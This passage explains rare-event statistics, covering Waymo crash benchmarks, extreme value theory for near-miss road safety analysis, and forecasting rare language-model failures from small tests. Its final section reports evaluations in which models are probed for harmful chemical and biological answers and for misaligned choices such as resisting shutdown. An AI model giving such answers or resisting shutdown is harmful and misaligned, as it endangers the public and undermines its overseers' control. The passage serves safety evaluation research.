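In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same rule to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the national rate. The national rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance. It is unclear whether it did so without a death, because the hub puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, and none, some or all of the three confirmed crashes could have been fatal. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. One fatal crash or none would be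 significantly fewer than six at the 5% level (one-sided), but two or three would not.

Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths and will add that category later. Its cars have since been involved in at least one fatal crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the hub's five areas, but the hub counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include a similar crash within those areas.

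### Showing that the death rate is lower

The rule of three applies only while nobody has died. A fleet with half the human death rate will eventually have deaths, and the question becomes how far it must drive before the difference is clear. Let μ be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over that distance. The fleet would cause μ/2 on average. A Poisson count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average, so a two-sided 5% test has 80% power when

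μ/2 = 1.96√μ + 0.84√(μ/2).

The solution is μ ≈ 26. With 26 deaths expected, the reduction is significant under the exact test if the fleet has 16 or fewer. A fleet averaging 13 deaths would have 16 or fewer about 83% of the time.

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers travel about 2.2 billion miles for every 26 deaths. Waymo has covered an eighth of that distance. It added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need more than nine years to cover the rest, though its fleet is growing.

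A successful test would show only that the fleet's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Showing that it is at most half the human rate would take about 4.3 billion miles, even if the fleet's true rate were only a quarter of the human rate.

However, these distances depend heavily on the size of the effect. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 95%, as they appear to have done for serious injuries, about 310 million miles would be enough. Human drivers would cause an average of 3.7 deaths over that distance, so zero deaths would be a statistically significant improvement, and Waymo's cars would have an 83% chance of achieving it. The number of miles needed therefore ranges from slightly more than Waymo has driven to many times more, depending on what they are meant to measure.

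### Which crashes count

Most disputes about these figures concern the human benchmark, and the confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty about it. One problem is that companies and human drivers report different kinds of incidents. Until June 2025, a federal order required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, including a scraped undercarriage. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if the damage exceeds a threshold, such as $1,000 in California, and they often fail to report even those crashes.

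Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading 736 incident descriptions and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" for 25 incidents, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. They counted the first two groups, which gives the rate ratio of 0.32, with a statistical interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Counting only the "yes" incidents would give 0.12. Counting every incident would give 1.8, almost twice the human rate, but that comparison is unfair because it includes every Waymo contact and only the human crashes reported to police. Even so, the range from 0.12 to 1.8 shows that the definition matters much more than the statistical uncertainty.

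Deciding which incidents count as reportable gets easier as severity rises, but severe incidents are also the rarest. In the full IIHS sample, all six incidents with a serious injury were clearly reportable, while fewer than half of those with a minor injury were even possibly reportable.

Unreported crashes make the human crash rate look too low. Waymo corrects for this in its injury benchmark by using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The correction raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those reductions may be understated.

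### Which roads

Waymo's cars drive mostly in dense parts of a few warm cities, where crash rates are higher than the national average. The hub therefore uses crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

These adjustments can have a very large effect. In San Francisco, the hub's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably reflects geography, since the IIHS study uses the whole urban area and does not adjust for where Waymo drives. The pairing least favourable to Waymo compares the hub's count of every alleged injury with the lower human rate. Waymo's rate is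 still 47% lower in that comparison, but this is well short of the headline figure of 90% for the city.

For crashes of all severities, the IIHS study found that Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Among the other cities, San Francisco had the smallest reduction, at 35%, with an interval of 4% to 58% based on 25 crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes were reportable.

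### Which drivers

Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo once took a similar view. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company sought a benchmark based on "a nominal safe driver's behavior" in certain situations.

Waymo now replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. For serious injuries, the objection affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one. If the worst drivers caused two-thirds of the human serious-injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, the other drivers would have had about 19 such crashes over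 Waymo's distance, rather than the 58 for all drivers. Waymo's 3 would still be an 84% reduction.

Newer cars explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones. A benchmark for professional drivers is harder to build. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it had data on only about a million driverless miles. Waymo says no public data would allow this comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

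Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That is a good reply, because if empty seats explained most of the benefit, airbag crashes would have fallen much less.

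Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the operator usually has the most complete information and also an interest in the result. The IIHS study only partly solves this problem, because it takes its mileage from Waymo. It also leaves out Waymo's competitors, which publish few or no mileage figures. One of them, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's good record therefore cannot represent driverless cars in general.

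### Do minor crashes predict deaths?

Minor crashes are common enough for researchers to compare driverless cars with human drivers quickly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles were already enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the least severe events. If deaths fell in proportion to minor crashes, researchers could estimate the effect on deaths without waiting for billions of miles of driving.

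The hub's data can be used to test whether injury crashes predict serious-injury crashes. Among human drivers, 58 of every 1,024 injury crashes (5.7%) are serious. At that share, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about 10 serious ones, and the chance of 3 or fewer would be less than 1%. There were 3. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since Waymo counts alleged injuries that a police report might leave out. Still, the number of injury crashes was a poor predictor of the number of serious ones, in this case overestimating it for Waymo.

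The forecast fails because Waymo's mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers, but its 88 front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. Many of these involve another driver hitting a slow or stopped Waymo, so the human ratio of deaths to injuries doesn't apply.

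Driverless cars might greatly reduce deaths, because speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes and Waymo's software is designed to avoid all three. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause. Researchers can also use extreme value theory to estimate the risk of rare crashes from more common near misses, but this method also misses dangers that don't produce near misses first.

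### Software updates and shared faults

Adding up all 271 million miles treats Waymo's system as a single driver, but Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times. If a new release behaves differently, the old miles are evidence about a system no longer in use. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If the count restarted every quarter, a quarter without deaths would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national human rate. At that mileage, data on deaths alone could not show that any single release was as safe as human drivers.

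Waymo defends pooling by arguing that recent miles make up most of the total, that smaller groups would have too little power, and that studies of automatic braking also combine different manufacturers. It relies on separate tests to approve each release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect. For predicting the next release, old miles should get only partial weight, and the crash record is not enough to determine how much. Insurers face the same problem when a customer's business changes, and they use credibility weighting, which blends the customer's own record with outside information.

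A shared fault is more serious because it breaks the assumption of independence. Every car running the same software may fail in the same unusual conditions, whereas one person's mistake at a junction does not make thousands of others repeat it. In a mild example, Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline linked in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

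For faults of this kind, the relevant unit of exposure is the release, because all the miles driven on one release share its faults. Suppose a company has put out 20 releases without a disaster. The exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, on the chance that the next release contains a disastrous fault, however many miles the cars have driven. If such a fault killed 20 people before the company withdrew the release, the average could be as high as 2.8 deaths per release, compared with about 0.6 deaths that human drivers would cause over a quarter's 50 million miles.

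## Judging road changes from near misses

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new road layout is safer, just as they are for a new driverless car. A longer turning lane affects one intersection, which may have only one or two crashes a year. To evaluate turn lanes, the US Federal Highway Administration gathered crash data from 280 improved intersections and 300 similar unimproved ones. A city that has changed three intersections cannot gather that much data, and it would want to judge the changes before people are hurt.

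Near misses are far more common than crashes, and a camera can record hundreds in a day. Engineers therefore use them as a substitute outcome, which they measure because crashes are too rare. Extreme value theory links near misses to crashes.

### From video to a crash forecast

Software first tracks every road user in the video and calculates how close each pair came to colliding. One measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and both measures are zero in a crash.

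The analyst then keeps only the closest encounters, fits a distribution to their gaps and extends it to a gap of zero to estimate the chance that a close encounter becomes a crash. Multiplying that chance by the number of close encounters in a year gives the crash forecast. Analysts put a minus sign in front of each gap because the theory deals with large values. A value of −0.5 seconds then counts as more extreme than −2, and a crash is any value of zero or above.

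An older method estimated the number of crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists the advantages of the newer method, which needs neither a fixed ratio nor crash records.

### The largest value in each block

The oldest branch of the theory uses block maxima. The analyst divides the recording into equal blocks, such as ten-minute periods, and keeps the most extreme value from each. The central limit theorem has a counterpart for maxima. If the rescaled maximum of n independent values converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution has one of three forms.

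Three simple cases show where the forms come from:

- With exponential values, the chance that the largest is below ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel form.
- With Pareto values of at least 1, the chance that the largest is below n^(1/α)·x is (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)). This is the Fréchet form, and it has a heavy tail.
- With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the largest is below 1 − x/n is (1 − x/n)^n, which approaches exp(−x). This is a case of the Weibull form, which has a maximum.

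A single formula, the generalised extreme value distribution, covers all three:

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. The Fréchet form has a positive ξ, the Weibull form a negative one, and the Gumbel form is the limit as ξ approaches zero. The nuclear accident costs with α = 0.55 correspond to ξ ≈ 1.8. For near misses, by contrast, Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023), in *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval Road Safety*, estimated a negative ξ at all 15 intersections they studied. Their ξ describes how close road users came to crashing, so a negative value does not mean that the crashes themselves are mild.

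### Everything beyond a threshold

Block maxima waste data. If three cars nearly hit pedestrians within the same ten minutes, the analyst keeps one encounter and discards two. The alternative is to choose a threshold u and keep every value beyond it. For a high enough threshold, the amount y by which values exceed it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

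The shape ξ is the same as for block maxima, though σ generally differs. An ordinary Pareto tail is a special case with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the distribution ends σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold, so anything further has probability zero.

To find the chance of passing a level z that nobody has yet observed, we multiply by the share of all values that exceed the threshold:

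P(X > z) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Researchers use the same formula to forecast a language model's rarest failures.

Suppose a camera records 200 encounters with a gap below 1.5 seconds in 40 hours of daytime traffic, and the fitted values are σ = 0.35 and ξ = −0.2. A crash lies 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is

(1 − 0.2 × 1.5/0.35)^5 = (1/7)^5 ≈ 1 in 16,800.

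Twelve hours of daytime traffic a day comes to 4,380 hours a year, and therefore about 21,900 such encounters. The forecast is 1.3 crashes a year, although the camera recorded none.

### How far the forecast can move

That forecast depends heavily on ξ. The table keeps σ at 0.35 and changes only the shape.

| ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a crash | Forecast crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
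| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.22 | 1 in 450,000 | 0.05 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 16,800 | 1.3 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 960 | 23 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 270 | 81 |
| 0 | 1 in 73 | 300 |

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.057 for 200 encounters. That is too few encounters to distinguish an intersection where crashes are impossible from one with 23 a year. A fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ, which partly offsets the rise in estimated crashes, but allowing for this still gives about 10 crashes a year at ξ = −0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 6,400 close encounters, or 1,280 hours of video.

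The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. If the threshold is too mild, the data include ordinary driving, which the generalised Pareto distribution may not fit, and if it is too strict, few encounters remain. Analysts look for a range of thresholds in which the choice makes little difference, because a generalised Pareto distribution that holds beyond one threshold also holds beyond every stricter one, with the same shape ξ and a scale that changes by ξ times the change in threshold.

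In the example, a stricter threshold of 1.0 second would leave about 37 encounters, with ξ still −0.2 and σ reduced to 0.25. The chance of a crash per encounter would rise to (1 − 0.2 × 1.0/0.25)^5, or 1 in 3,125. These changes would offset each other, so the forecast would still be 1.3 crashes a year. A forecast that changes a lot with the threshold therefore suggests that the model is wrong or there are too few data.

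Analysts usually check the threshold with graphs. They plot the estimates of ξ and the adjusted scale σ − ξu against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. They also plot the average excess beyond each threshold, which should follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). Judging where a line becomes straight is subjective, and the choice can greatly affect the results.

Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, studied rear-end conflicts at three intersections in Surrey, Canada. One intersection averaged 3.3 crashes a year. A threshold of 0.9 seconds, chosen from graphs, gave a forecast of 357 crashes a year there. Setting the threshold by quantile regression, which lets it vary with traffic conditions, gave 199. Their preferred model, which estimates the threshold together with its other parameters,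 put it at about 1.6 seconds and forecast 3.5 crashes a year, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38.

The forecast of 3.5 crashes is less impressive than it looks. At the model's average parameter values, the fitted distribution stops about 0.04 seconds short of a crash, which implies no crashes. The forecast averages over many plausible sets of parameters, and only the sets in which the distribution reaches zero seconds contribute to it. Four similar models, which differ only in how they treat milder conflicts, gave forecasts from 3.7 to 131.

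The recordings also covered only three or four hours per intersection, whereas the National Academies' *Video-Based Conflict Analysis* (2024) aimed for about 60 hours per site.

### Longer left-turn bays

A left-turn bay is an extra lane where drivers wait to turn. If it is too short, the queue spills into the lane beside it. Zheng, Sayed and Tageldin (2018), in *Before-after safety analysis using extreme value theory*, evaluated longer bays at three intersections with traffic lights. They filmed these intersections and matched control intersections before and after the change, and fitted generalised extreme value distributions to the times to collision. Estimated crashes fell by 63.9%, and the most severe conflicts by 73.2%.

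The control intersections matter because traffic or weather can change everywhere at once. Analysts allow for this with an odds ratio, here the after-to-before ratio of estimated crashes at the treated sites divided by the same ratio at the controls. If estimated crashes fell from 10 to 4 at treated sites and from 10 to 9 at controls, the odds ratio would be 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. In *A full Bayes approach for traffic conflict-based before–after safety evaluation*, Zheng and Sayed (2019) reanalysed the project with a single model for three treated and three control intersections and found an odds ratio of 0.409, a 59% fall in estimated crashes relative to the controls.

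Recorded crashes fell by 56.2%, which is close to both estimates. This is encouraging because engineers comparing road layouts need the change in crashes more than the exact number. If a method overestimates crashes tenfold both before and after a road is changed, the error cancels in the percentage change. But this is only one project, and an error in ξ doesn't cancel this way.

Hewett and colleagues show how large that problem can be. They studied 15 intersections in a North American city, eight of which began giving pedestrians a five-second head start over cars turning left. Their data covered 12 hours a day from March to June 2018, before the change, and from August to October, after it, or about 2,570 hours per intersection in total. They took the smallest post-encroachment time in each ten-minute period, then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the values beyond a threshold,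 letting σ differ before and after the change.

At the first intersection, σ fell by 29%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 37%. A smaller σ means fewer encounters come close to a crash. At most of the treated intersections, the interval for the change in σ excluded zero. Near misses cluster at busy times, so neighbouring values are not independent, and treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow. Hewett and colleagues modelled the dependence. The common alternative is to keep only the worst value in each cluster. At the first intersection, this left 107 values and an interval that included zero.

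They measured the benefit by σ and did not convert it into crashes. Their average estimates for the first intersection imply that the chance of an encounter beyond the threshold being a crash falls from about 1 in 420 to 1 in 620,000, a 1,500-fold reduction. Varying only the change in σ across its 95% interval gives reductions from 35-fold to more than 100 billion-fold. The threshold there was 5.7 seconds, so the calculation extrapolates a long way, from the mildest encounters in the data to a crash. The study provides good evidence that gaps became longer, but it can't support a figure for crashes prevented.

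### Forecasts compared with crash records

*A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* reviews an early comparison of the threshold and block maxima methods for lane-change crashes on freeways. The threshold method did better, but prediction errors were relatively high.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried to forecast crashes from simulated near misses instead of filmed ones. This would let engineers compare road designs before building them. They simulated five intersections in Leeds, England, with a machine-learning model of driving trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They ran each simulation for an hour, repeated it five times and applied the threshold method to the near misses.

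When they fitted each run separately and averaged the forecasts, the averages for all five intersections fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the runs before fitting, only three did. A conventional simulator with fixed driving rules and default settings produced no useful forecasts. At four of the five intersections, its ξ was below −1, where the standard estimates are unreliable.

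All five forecasts fell within their intervals, but this is a weak test because the real crash counts were so small. Three crashes in three years, for example, give an interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals.

The calculation also scales morning-peak traffic up to all 8,760 hours of the year, which should make the forecast too high. The fitted distribution gives a chance per encounter, but the calculation leaves out the number of encounters beyond the threshold, which should make the forecast too low. The forecast may agree with real crashes partly because these errors offset each other.

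The worst forecast was for Dhaka, Bangladesh. Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, recorded about 141,000 conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles in 18 hours of video from nine intersections. The standard formula forecast 388,392 crashes over five years, but the records showed 36.

They attribute the error to habitual risk-taking. Pedestrians in Dhaka routinely walk through moving traffic and accept very small gaps, so a small gap is a much weaker sign of danger than the formula assumes. After they adjusted the formula, the forecast fell to 41. However, analysts have to choose a confidence level for the adjustment, and the researchers recommend choosing it again for each new location. Another version of their model fitted the near misses almost equally well but forecast 566 crashes with the same adjustment. The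 researchers needed crash records to tell which forecast was better, although the method is supposed to work without them.

### When near misses and crashes have different causes

All these forecasts depend on the assumption that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes this as an assumption that behaviour is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This is plausible when crashes and near misses come from the same mistake, such as misjudging the speed of an approaching car, but less so when most near misses involve attentive people who choose small gaps and most crashes involve someone who never saw the other vehicle.

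The Leeds simulations illustrate that a model can produce realistic near misses without producing realistic crashes. At an intersection that really had 2.7 crashes a year, the machine-learning model produced realistic near misses but crashes at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year. At three of the other intersections it produced no crashes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned how people get into and out of conflicts but not how they crash, because its training data contained many near misses and hardly any crashes.

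A comparison can be badly distorted if crashes have a second cause that rarely shows up in near misses. Suppose the intersection in the worked example has 1.3 crashes a year from misjudged gaps and one more from drivers looking at their phones, and that distracted drivers cause only ten near misses a year. Forty hours of video would have a 91% chance of containing none of those ten. If a new layout prevents 90% of the crashes from misjudged gaps and none of the others, the forecast from near misses will fall by 90%, but actual crashes will fall from 2.3 to 1.13 a year, or by 51%. As with the nuclear reforms, moderate events can become rarer while the worst ones continue.

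Something similar may have happened in Penticton, Canada, where the city rebuilt right-turn lanes to give drivers a better view of approaching traffic. Zheng and Sayed (2019), in *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis*, compared three rebuilt intersections with one control. Extremely serious conflicts fell by about 34% overall, but those between merging vehicles fell only slightly, and that drop was not statistically significant. Merging drivers left shorter times to collision after the change, possibly because the better view made them more aggressive.

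The shorter times may mean that drivers took greater risks, which would make merging more dangerous. But drivers may instead have been able to judge gaps better, in which case the same time to collision may now carry less risk than before, as small gaps seem to in Dhaka. Near-miss data alone cannot separate these explanations, because the new layout may have changed how risky each near miss is as well as how often near misses happen.

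Analysing each type of conflict separately, as the Penticton study did, prevents a large fall in one type from hiding a lack of progress in another. It also helps account for severity, since merging and rear-end collisions at the same intersection may differ in how much harm they do. A forecast based only on time gaps gives every crash equal weight, so a layout that replaced frequent slow collisions with fewer fast ones would appear to be an improvement even if more people died.

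## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures from a small test

A language model's refusal of a dangerous request can also be a near miss. The model's replies are partly random, so it may comply if the user sends the same request a thousand more times. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% is much closer to failure than one at 0.0001%, though a test that samples each query once would probably record both as safe.

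In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 1,000 queries is still consistent with three million failures in a billion queries. Measuring how close each query came to failure gives more information than counting failures.

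### Extending a straight line

The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test query and converting it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a p of 1% has a score of −1.5 and a p of 50% has a score of 0.4. Scores have no upper limit, although p cannot exceed 1, so extending a trend in the scores never gives an impossible probability.

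The survival probability S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a straight line among the riskiest queries:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where the slope a is negative. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score gets a survival probability of about 1/1,000, the second highest about 2/1,000 and so on.

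Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting back gives p = exp(−e^(−Q)). The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has p = 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has p = 0.0001. −log p is 13.8 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so it shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the scores follow a straight line, −log p keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, to 6.1 for the 1-in-10,000 query and 4.1 for the 1-in-100,000 query. The p of that last query is e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%. The formula gives the same answer with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, while the misprinted version would give 99.6%.

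Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. One is the worst-query risk, the highest p among n queries, which they estimate as the value of p at Q(n). Another is the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If the example's line holds throughout, the average p is about 1.3 in a million. A million queries then have a 74% chance of producing at least one failure, even though the 1-in-a-million query has a p of 6.5%. All three quantities describe how likely failures are, so a developer has to assess separately how severe the failures would be.

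The straight line holds if the scores have an exponential tail, which leads to the Gumbel form, one of the three limiting forms that also appear in crash forecasting. Under extreme value theory, this form is possible but not guaranteed. Jones and colleagues support it by comparing trying more queries to training a model for longer, where the logarithm of the model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises.

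In effect, they set the shape parameter ξ to zero instead of estimating it. Fixing ξ makes forecasts steadier but leaves out the uncertainty about whether zero is right, and the crash forecasts were very sensitive to ξ.

### Tests on models from 2024

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured the probability that a target model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this directly from the model's output probabilities, whereas estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of replies.

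The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared the straight line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends that curve.

The straight line had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, while the log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

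The straight line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The straight line was much more accurate with a larger test. With 100 test queries and 10,000 later ones, its error was 2.15, no better than the log-normal fit's 2.10. With 1,000 test queries, its error was 1.29, against 2.03 for the log-normal fit.

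The table gives average errors on the same logarithmic scale for this test and others in the paper.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts causing a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

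The last two rows come from a test of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Each prompt gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role, like that of a medical or sales assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The straight-line fit did better on individual questions, but when the researchers combined questions in groups of ten, the log-normal fit had a slightly smaller average error in the probability itself, 0.056 against 0.073.

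Counting one exact sentence misses every other wording of the same instructions, so in a smaller test the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above 50% at deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time and would have been falsely reassuring the other 25%.

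All these models date from 2024, so the error sizes may not apply to later models. The forecasts also extended each test by a factor of at most about 1,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that the larger factor is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

### Later uses of elicitation probabilities

Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 queries (309 questions with 25 wordings each). They used 30% of the queries to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds.

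This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it forecasts zero risk whenever τ is above the highest p in the test, because F(τ) is then 1. This limitation matters less when the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the test, as it was here, than when it is a million times as large.

Other researchers estimate rare probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a more precise way to measure individual elicitation probabilities and suggests using the results in the straight-line forecast.

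*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for rare failures in stages. Each stage tests a batch of prompts, keeps the worst ones and generates variations on them for the next stage. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long replies. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and changing it changed the estimates substantially, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

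### Why the forecast tends to be too high

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts, one of which, the rank term, is noise that affects every model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly the 1-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies from test to test. On average, the logarithm of that rarity is about 0.58 higher than the method assumes. The gap is smaller for the second- and third-highest scores, so the fitted forecast rises too steeply on average.

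When deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the forecasts are too high on average. The average forecast would suit a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. In the worked example, forecasts from repeated tests of 1,000 queries would centre on a p of about 6%, while the p of the riskiest of the 100,000 deployment queries would centre on 2.5%.

The bias grows with the length of the forecast. On average, a tenfold extrapolation gives the value that would be correct for a deployment 2.2 times larger than the one being forecast, and a thousandfold extrapolation gives the value for one 9.6 times larger. This agrees with the tests by Jones and colleagues, in which underestimates were the minority and overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

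The scatter is larger than the bias. For a forecast about 20 times the size of the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply a standard deviation of about 3 units of log n, or a factor of 20 in deployment size. They show that assigning slightly different survival probabilities to the ten scores removes the bias. But no method of the same general kind that uses only those scores could cut the mean squared error by much more than half.

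A larger test helps by reducing the distance to extrapolate. It does not make the slope more precise, because the line still uses only ten scores. Using more scores usually reduces the noise, but it brings in less extreme queries, which may not lie on the same line.

### When the line bends

The curvature term is the error from a tail that is not straight. In the worked example, −log p shrank by a third between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 queries. If it then shrank by half at each tenfold step, the 1-in-100,000 query would have a p of 10%, six times the forecast. If it shrank by only a fifth at each step, that query would have a p of 0.28%, a sixth of the forecast. The method underestimates scores whose tail is heavier than exponential and overestimates those whose tail is lighter.

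The curvature depends on the model, so a safeguard can change it. If a safeguard changes the shape of the tail as well as lowering the scores, a forecast that was too high before may be too low afterwards.

### A dangerous kind of query missing from the test

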